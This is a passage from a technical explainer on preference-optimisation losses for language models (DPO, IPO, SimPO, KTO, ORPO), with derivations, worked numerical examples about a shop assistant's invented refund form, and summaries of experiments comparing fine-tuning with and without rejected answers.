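In the fine-tuning example, the correct reply A had probability 0.20, the 90-day form B had 0.30 and everything else, C, had 0.50. If their rewards are 1, −1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies A's probability by $e$, divides B's by $e$ and leaves C's unchanged. Dividing by the total, $Z = 1.154$, gives probabilities of 0.471, 0.096 and 0.433. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller, and the probabilities become 0.732, 0.020 and 0.248.

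$Z$ is easy to compute with three answers, but for a real language model it is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ without computing $Z$.

### Getting rid of the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

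$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, $\log Z$ is 0.143. Adding this to A's log-ratio of 0.857 gives A's reward of 1, and adding it to B's log-ratio of −1.143 gives B's reward of −1.

The term with $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so $Z$ cancels:

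$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This formula predicts people's choices from a language model's probabilities, with no reward in it. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. Each of the two terms then becomes an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log (\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and their difference is the margin. The loss, averaged over the pairs in the data, is

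$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The loss for a pair uses four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the model being trained and one for each under the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so its two log-probabilities never change. Training does not require the model to generate any text.

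Dropping $Z$ loses no generality. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they predict the same choices and lead to the same best model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that exactly one function in each family of such functions has the form of an implicit reward. Azar and colleagues later showed that DPO and RLHF share the same optimum even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided the reward-fitting problem has a finite solution.

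In the original method, the reference model generates both answers in a pair. But developers often reuse public preference data, and the model that generated those answers may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model to imitate the preferred answers, then using it as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO.

### What one update does

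The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Training moves against this gradient, which has three parts. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ raises the probability of the preferred answer, as SFT would. The term with the minus sign, the negative gradient, lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight that depends on how wrongly the implicit rewards rank the pair. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the first two terms and shows that both carry this weight.

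At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. If the margin falls to −1, the weight rises to 0.73. At a margin of 1 the weight is 0.27, and at 5 it is below 0.01, so pairs that the model has already separated have little effect on training.

The minus sign also determines which words an update affects. Before the first token where the two answers differ, their gradients are identical and cancel. From that token on, the update affects both answers. If the rejected reply begins "Yes, you can" and then describes the 90-day form, the update makes that description less probable after that opening. The SFT loss on correct replies has no term for what follows "Yes, you can". The DPO loss does, but it only discourages the rejected continuation and has no target for what the model should write instead.

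When Rafailov and colleagues left out DPO's weight, the model could degenerate. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the negative gradient, which pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less probable, so each drop in probability speeds up the next. DPO's weight slows this process because it shrinks as the gap between the good and bad answers widens.

Mao and colleagues argue that when two answers are nearly identical, as in mathematics, the weight on the pair falls too little as the model learns. In their example, two solutions differ only in whether 3 + 5 is 8 or 7, and the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The right digit is 16 times as likely, so the log-probabilities differ by 2.8, which a $\beta$ of 0.1 scales down to 0.28. If the reference model rated the digits equally, the weight has fallen only from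 0.5 to 0.43, even though the model has nearly learned the answer. Two refund replies that differ only in "30" and "90" would have the same problem.

### The three answers again

In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.8, an SFT step on the correct reply made the 90-day form more probable. A pairwise step uses the gradient of $\log p_A - \log p_B$. The softmax terms cancel, and with feature vectors $\phi_i$ the scores change by

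$$\Delta a_i = \eta\; \phi_i \cdot (\phi_A - \phi_B)$$

For a step with $\eta = 1$ and unit weight, A's score rises by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, B's falls by 0.2 and C's does not change. The table compares this with SFT steps of the same size.

| Answer | Before | 1 SFT step | 1 pairwise step | 7 SFT steps | 7 pairwise steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.326 | 0.247 | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| B (90-day form) | 0.30 | 0.392 | 0.248 | 0.279 | 0.053 |
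| C (everything else) | 0.50 | 0.282 | 0.505 | 0.064 | 0.361 |

The pairwise step lowers B's probability immediately, because whatever A and B have in common cancels. The same cancellation makes the step small. After seven steps, SFT has put more probability on the correct reply than pairwise training has, but it still produces the invented form more than a quarter of the time. Pairwise training has almost removed the form and left much of C's probability in place. Whether that is good depends on whether C is mostly acceptable rewordings of the 30-day rule or includes, for example, an invented 60-day form that no pair mentions.

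The table compares the directions of the updates, not their sizes. With $\beta = 0.1$, real DPO would multiply the first step by 0.05, and a developer would choose the learning rate accordingly.

### The gap and the level

The DPO loss depends on the model only through one number per pair. *The Reasoning Trap* makes this plain by rearranging the formula, as that paper (2025) subtracts the reference model's gap between the two log-probabilities from the trained model's gap. Writing $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, the change in the gap is

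$$h = (\ell^+ - \ell^-) - (\ell^+_{\text{ref}} - \ell^-_{\text{ref}})$$

and the loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18. Training could end in either of these ways:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
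| Both fall | −22 | −30 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| One rises, one falls | −15 | −23 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fall by 2 and 12, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2. If the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The loss depends only on the margin between the rewards, which is 1 in both cases, so it is the same even though the preferred answer has become about seven times less probable in the first case and 148 times more probable in the second.

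*C2-DPO* (2025) explains that a target value of the loss gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities, and that probabilities both close to zero can satisfy it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero makes the loss very low almost regardless of what happens to the preferred answer. If the log-probabilities in the example ended at −40 and −100, the loss would be only 0.002, although the preferred answer would be nearly 500 million times less probable than before. The loss does not later correct such a fall because, as *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out, the weight on a pair vanishes once the gap is large enough, however improbable both answers have become.

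The derivation began with a penalty for leaving the reference model, but that penalty is fully effective only if the data compare every possible answer with every other. The loss would then determine all the ratios between the answers' probabilities and, since probabilities add to one, the probabilities themselves. Real data contain only a few answers per prompt. Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, in which the data never include C. The loss then determines the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, but infinitely many models have that ratio. If the ratio is ten to one, A, B and C could have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, or of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.989.

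The formula therefore allows for a shop assistant that rarely mentions the 90-day form but also rarely gives the correct reply. Researchers have observed preferred answers becoming less probable during training, which they call likelihood displacement.

A positive margin also doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one. In the example, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 2 in log-probability, so the two become equally probable only when the margin reaches 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.598. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared the answers in real training pairs by average log-probability per token. After DPO, the preferred answer ranked higher in only about half of the pairs.

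### What beta does

In the derivation, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, the margin is $\beta$ times the growth, relative to the reference model, in the gap between the log-probabilities of the good and bad answers. To reach a margin of 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap has to grow by 10, which multiplies the odds between the answers by about 22,000. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the gap has to grow by only 2, which multiplies the odds by about seven. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model, consistent with its role in the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

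When people disagree, $\beta$ also determines how far a majority can shift the model. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the best margin is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and the odds of A against B change by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 58 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 2.25 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that if the reference model favours B by more than this factor, the optimal DPO model still produces B, the minority's choice, more often than A.

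### Preferences without exceptions

If everybody prefers A, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it approaches zero without reaching it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A is always chosen only if its reward is infinitely higher than the rejected answer's. Azar and colleagues showed that the optimal model then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model has no effect on the pair.

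Preference data are often unanimous even where people disagree. Most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair of answers, so every observed preference is unanimous. Even with three judges, an answer that 80% of people prefer would win all three votes about half the time.

Pushing the rejected answer's probability to zero is right for the 90-day form but wrong for a polite reply that lost to a slightly more polite one, and the loss does not distinguish between the two cases. In practice, the shrinking weight slows the growth of the margin, and a developer can stop training early. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF has some further protection because reward models in practice fall short of the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. DPO lacks this unintended protection because it has no separate reward model.

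Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed one. The resulting loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The gap now has a target. If $\tau$ is 0.1, training widens the gap by 5 and pushes back if it goes further. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives them equal probability and everybody prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 for every $\beta$. IPO's optimum is $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.62 for a $\tau$ of 1 and 0.993 for 0.1, so the developer can still control how far the model moves.

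Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training a softmax over three options on one comparison of each pair. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the overall winner at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed near the reference distribution when the penalty was strong. These experiments did not use a language model. Meng and colleagues later compared the methods on two versions of the Mistral model, and IPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

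IPO can also stop widening the gap too soon. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss while the model still ranks its two answers in the wrong order. In the example with log-probabilities of −20 and −18, a $\tau$ of 0.5 sets a target of 1, so a model with zero loss would still give the rejected answer a log-probability 1 higher than the preferred answer's. Like DPO, IPO constrains only the gap between the two log-probabilities, not their individual values.

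A simpler way to limit the margin is to stop widening it at a threshold. SLiC-HF, which appeared alongside DPO (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), uses the loss $\max(0, \delta - \ell^+ + \ell^-)$ plus an SFT term. The first term widens the margin with constant force until $\ell^+$ for the preferred answer exceeds $\ell^-$ for the rejected one by $\delta$, after which it has no effect.

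### Other losses that use the bad answer

Unlikelihood training penalises individual tokens. Applied to a whole rejected answer, it gives

$$-\ell^+ - \alpha \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

The added term lowers the score of a token with probability $p$ by $\alpha p$. This reduction shrinks as the token becomes rare, which avoids the runaway fall that Mao and colleagues describe but also means the term does little about a mistake that is already rare. The term uses no reference model and does not compare the two answers. A developer who applied it to whole replies would also penalise words that the good and bad replies share. Welleck and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the correct next token from the tokens to be penalised.

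SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, keeps the comparison and drops the reference model. It replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that determines what the model writes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n^+}\,\ell^+ - \frac{\beta}{n^-}\,\ell^- - \gamma\right)$$

Here $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by length matters because a long answer has a low total log-probability however good it is. Meng and colleagues found that without the division, the model began to produce longer and worse text. They recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Since the loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, they rely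 on a low learning rate and varied data to do so.

KTO, which stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, does not need pairs. Each answer only has to carry a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a customer's thumbs up or thumbs down. With $r = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the losses are

$$\lambda_D\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\bigr) \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\bigr) \text{ if undesirable}$$

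The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues compute it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones compensate for unequal numbers of each. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting each good answer ten to fifteen times as heavily as each bad one.

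KTO also differs from DPO on hard cases. It adjusts the model most on answers whose probability is near the baseline, and less on answers far above or below it. If an answer labelled bad has become far more probable than the baseline, KTO has little effect on it, whereas DPO gives a badly misranked pair nearly full weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects KTO against wrong labels, but acknowledge that it may also discard difficult examples the model needs.

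ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, combines SFT and the comparison in one stage without a reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from the complaint that the SFT loss contains no penalty for rejected answers, and add one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\frac{\ell^+}{n^+} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P^+/(1-P^+)}{P^-/(1-P^-)}\right), \qquad P^{\pm} = e^{\ell^{\pm}/n^{\pm}}$$

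$P$ is a typical probability per token. Hong and colleagues used small values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 0.25 in their larger models, so imitation still makes up most of the loss. The gradient's factor of $1/(1-P)$ grows as the answer becomes more probable, although they write that the gradient is amplified when an answer is improbable.

The most direct way to fix the level is to add an SFT term to DPO:

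$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta h) - \alpha\, \frac{\ell^+}{n^+}$$

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this loss for mathematics and finds that the extra term keeps the preferred answers from becoming less probable. *AIPO* (2024) adds the same kind of term to a modified DPO loss and cites the report on Meta's Llama 3 as a precedent. Mao and colleagues accept that such terms prevent collapse on mathematical data, but note that they give poor results on popular chat benchmarks and add another constant to tune.

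The earlier example shows how these losses differ. Suppose both answers have 20 tokens, and the tokens within each answer are equally probable. The table gives each loss at the start, when both log-probabilities fall, to −22 and −30, and when they move apart, to −15 and −23.

| Loss | Start | Both fall | One rises, one falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, per token | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Unlikelihood, per token ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
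| DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| IPO ($\tau = 0.05$) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$) | 1.46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KTO, sum of both answers ($\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| ORPO ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| DPO with an SFT term ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

DPO, IPO and SimPO give the two outcomes the same loss. KTO distinguishes them slightly, because it compares each answer with a baseline instead of with the other answer. Under ORPO, the outcome in which both answers become less probable has a higher loss than no training, because the SFT term outweighs the small penalty on the rejected answer. The numbers in different rows are not comparable, and a loss that distinguishes the outcomes does not necessarily produce a better assistant. But if a developer wants the preferred answer to become more probable and uses a loss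 that does not include this aim, training may not achieve it.

### Which of these are in use

Researchers still used most of these methods in 2025 and 2026. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, describes both DPO and an iterative version of it. In each round of the iterative version, the current model helps produce new pairs, and training continues on those. This keeps the rejected answers close to the model's current mistakes.

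*The Reasoning Trap* applies DPO to models that use software tools. When a task requires a missing tool, the preferred answer is an honest statement that the model cannot do the task. The shop could similarly prefer "I don't know of such a form" to a description of an invented one. This would give the model something to write instead of making up a form.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO for safety training, partly because the reward in DPO is unbounded. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO's separate labels to make reasoning models more factual. *MDPO* (2025), on mathematics, builds on SimPO and calls it one of the most popular preference methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that SimPO saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters by dropping the reference model, but warns that it can be less stable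 than DPO when training is aggressive.

Researchers now use unlikelihood training mainly as a point of comparison, as in the 2026 paper on negation that tests it alongside SFT and DPO. All of this evidence is about research and teaching, and it does not show how often companies use each loss for the models they release.

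## Experiments that train on the same pairs with and without the bad answer

The online shop could test the claim by training two copies of its assistant, one on correct replies alone and the other on the same replies paired with the assistant's mistakes. Any difference between the copies would come from the bad answers or from the different training method.

Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2023, mostly with DPO as the second method. Most measured the general quality of the answers, and few counted how often the model still made a particular mistake after training.

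### The first comparison

Rafailov and colleagues made such a comparison in the paper that introduced DPO. They started with GPT-J, an open language model that other developers had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one copy on only the preferred summaries from a public set of human comparisons, and another on the full pairs with DPO. GPT-4 then judged each model's summaries against reference summaries of the same posts.

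The model trained with DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, and a model trained with RLHF won 57%. The model trained to imitate the preferred summaries was hardly better than the model it started from.

The starting model may have had little to learn from the preferred summaries. They came from a model trained in much the same way, so they were probably only a little better than what the starting model could already write.

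GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it seems to have judged imitation more harshly than they did. People preferred DPO's summaries to the RLHF model's in 58% of cases, and preferred the starting model's summaries to the RLHF model's in 43%, a gap of 15 points. GPT-4's figures were 54% and 32%, a gap of 22 points.

In a smaller test on film reviews, a classifier supplied the preferences. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a form of unlikelihood training on the same rejected reviews as DPO. DPO scored higher at a given distance from the reference model, so the results depended on the choice of loss as well as on the bad answers.

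In a further test on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to the preferred answers in the data. That comparison is less even, because the DPO model had an extra stage of training, in which it first imitated the preferred answers.

### Good answers that the model rarely gives

Tajwar and colleagues designed tests to find out when the negative gradient helps. In the simplest one, each answer was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and they scored it with a known formula. One formula favoured tokens that the starting model rarely produced, and another favoured tokens that it already produced often.

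One of the methods tested imitates only the best of several answers to a prompt. The researchers then added a single term to its loss to lower the probability of the worse answers, much as unlikelihood training does. With this term, the method scored far higher under both formulas and roughly matched IPO, which trains on pairs. This is a cleaner test than comparing SFT with DPO, because the rest of the loss stayed the same.

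When the formula favoured common tokens, the best method without a negative gradient came closer to IPO. In an even simpler version with one-token answers, imitating the best answer beat IPO under that formula.

They then moved to language models and used preferences about length, which are easy to measure:

- When shorter answers were always better, DPO produced much shorter answers than SFT on the preferred ones.
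- When the best length was the average length in the dataset, which the starting model already tended to produce, the two methods did about equally well.
- When shorter answers were better and the researchers had artificially shortened 95% of the answers in the data, DPO again moved the model further than SFT.

Finally, they trained a small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a larger public dataset. DPO improved the scores more than SFT in both cases. A reward model produced the scores, and on AlpacaFarm it had also labelled the training pairs, which may have favoured DPO because it used those labels more fully than SFT did.

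Bad answers helped more when they were newly generated. Tajwar and colleagues had the model write new answers during training, ranked them with a reward model and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. In the two tests that rewarded short answers, this method beat both reinforcement learning and DPO on a fixed dataset.

The shop's assistant is usually right, so the average-length test is the closest to its case. But these tests measured average scores, and a mistake in one conversation in a thousand barely affects an average. The results give the shop some reason to expect good typical replies from SFT, but much less reason to expect the 90-day form to disappear.

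### Answers worse than the model's own

If the preferred answers are worse than what a model already writes, imitating them should make the model worse. Any improvement from training on the pairs would then have to come from the comparison between the two answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built several experiments on this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

They first removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback. What remained came from models that ranked below two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They then trained both versions of Llama 3 on the remaining data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

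| Model | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the larger model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 78.2 to 59.9, but lowered its score for general reasoning by less than one point. DPO raised the IFEval score to 81.1. Both methods slightly lowered the model's score for writing code.

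Geng and colleagues propose that the difference between two answers, which they call the delta, can show a model which way to improve, even if both answers are worse than the model's own.

The researchers tested the idea on bold section headings because they could count them. They asked Llama-3.2-3B to include these headings in its answers, and before training, it wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. They then trained it on answers with a fixed number of headings.

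| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to prefer three headings to two used the same starting model, loss and kinds of answer as training it to prefer two to three. Reversing the preference changed the result from 81.1 headings to 1.1. In a control where both answers had three headings, DPO barely changed the count, so the increase was not a general effect of DPO.

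The winning model also overused headings, turning nearly every word into one. In one example the count rose from 5 to 89. The model could learn from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Similarly, a shop that always preferred the slightly more apologetic of two replies could end up with an assistant that apologises far too much. However, SFT on answers with nine headings also overshot, to 24.6, so the negative gradient may not be the only cause.

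Another experiment used the model's own answers as the preferred ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B supplied the rejected answers. The model had nothing new to learn from imitating its own answers, and SFT lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7. From the same starting point, DPO raised the average to 64.3, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The hypothesis predicts this order, but a gain of 0.4 is small, and Geng and colleagues note about another experiment that results can depend on the random seed.

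### Matching a much more expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues also tried weak pairs on a larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI had built the preference data for its open Tülu 3 models by collecting answers from many models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more, and paying about $10,000 to have GPT-4o grade them. Geng and colleagues instead used two small Qwen models, without grading the answers. The model with three billion parameters wrote every preferred answer, and the one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected answer.

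They trained the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 on these pairs, and its average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original preference data gave 63.0. Developers of released models have since used such weak pairs.

Some of the improvement in mathematics could have come from good examples, because the larger Qwen model, which wrote the preferred answers, scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the Tülu model scored 31.2. Pairs from the two smallest Qwen models give stronger evidence that a model can improve without examples from a better one. The model that wrote the preferred answers in those pairs scored 66.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the Tülu model scored 76.0. Training on the pairs still raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8.

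With other pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. DPO with preferred answers from the three-billion-parameter model improved the Tülu model more than SFT on answers from a model 24 times as large. But the Tülu model had already trained on answers from people and from GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to gain from further imitation.

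Two datasets made the Tülu model worse. In each, the largest Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and one of the two next-largest wrote the rejected ones, so even the rejected answers were much better than the Tülu model's own. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught the model to avoid good behaviour. The shop would run a similar risk if it rejected an expert's reply because another expert had written a slightly better one.

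The pairs also differed in ways that nobody intended to teach. Training on the best weak dataset made the model easier to jailbreak, that is, to get round its safety training with specially written prompts. Its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so preferring its answers probably trained the model in the wrong direction on this point. The model still refused openly unsafe requests as often as before.

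### Why two weak teachers might help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two classes. A vector $\theta$ of length one describes each classifier, and $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the correct one. A classifier with a larger $\alpha$ is more accurate.

A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

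$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

The component of this direction along the correct vector is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive even if the student is better than both teachers. The teachers' errors also push the student at right angles to the correct vector. But in thousands of dimensions, these errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so a short period of training helps. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

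The improvement may be tiny. If the errors are completely unrelated, the geometry implies that the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to about 57%, below either teacher's.

Imitation also does surprisingly well in this setting. A student that briefly imitates the 70% teacher would peak at about 81.8%, because its own errors are unrelated to the teacher's. The theorem therefore explains how weak pairs can help, but not why SFT on weak answers harmed Llama so much. Pairs have a clearer advantage when both teachers are worse than chance, since imitating either would then make the student less accurate.

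### How much the bad answer adds

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO learns mainly from the preferred answers. They started from the same Tülu model, collected five answers to each prompt, and ranked them from best to worst with a reward model. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback.

When the rejected answer was always the worst one and the preferred answer improved from the second-worst to the best, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was always the best one and only the rejected answer changed, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

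A further experiment kept the preferred answers the same and changed only the rejected ones, to widen or narrow the gap in quality between the two. This changed the results by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap roughly constant changed them by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Changing the quality of the bad answer is different from removing it, however. Pan and colleagues also ran SFT on the best answers alone, and their results together allow a direct comparison:

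| Training on UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best preferred to the model's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best preferred to second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best preferred to worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

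On the chat benchmark, SFT gained 23.1 points, and DPO with the worst answers gained 23.8. If the shop wanted only pleasant, fluent replies, it could probably train without the bad answers.

The other benchmarks are less favourable to SFT. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so it is the closest of the five to the shop's problem. SFT raised that score by 10.3 points, and DPO with the worst answers raised it by 15.4. SFT slightly lowered the scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction-following, whereas DPO raised both by about three points. Good answers account for most of the improvement in this study, but the bad ones also appear to help.

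Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain why the quality of the rejected answers matters so little. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers, and the two answers in a pair are independent, DPO's optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the 90-day form never appears among the preferred replies, the numerator is zero, and so is the form's optimal probability, whether the form appears in a tenth of the rejected replies or in nine tenths. If it appears in neither set, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the data do not determine its probability. By this formula, the shop needs the mistake to appear among its rejected replies, but not many times.

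### When the rejected answers are not selected

In the third row of the table, the model being trained wrote a new rejected answer at each step. The results were nearly identical to SFT's. Pan and colleagues prove that this should happen when $\beta$ is small, since the DPO gradient then approximately equals the SFT gradient plus a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The push against the rejected answers is then proportional to the average gradient over everything the model might write, which is

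$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The pushes against different answers cancel on average because the probabilities always add to one. In the refund example, training would push down the correct reply 20% of the time, the 90-day form 30% of the time and other replies 50% of the time. It pushes down the common replies more often, but each push raises the other replies.

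The result is strong evidence that rejecting a model's answers indiscriminately teaches it little. It is weaker evidence about rejecting only the model's mistakes, which someone has to recognise first. If the shop picks out the replies that mention the 90-day form, the average no longer covers everything the model writes, so the cancellation no longer occurs.

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues started from the same model but disagree about how good the preferred answers need to be. The model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with weak Qwen pairs and 36.5 with the best preferred and worst rejected answers, though the comparison is rough because the number of prompts and the amount of tuning differed. Geng and colleagues found that better preferred answers helped until they were about as good as the model's own, and that further improvement mattered little. The findings would be consistent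 if many of the lower-ranked answers in Pan and colleagues' study were below that level.

### Turning mistakes into questions

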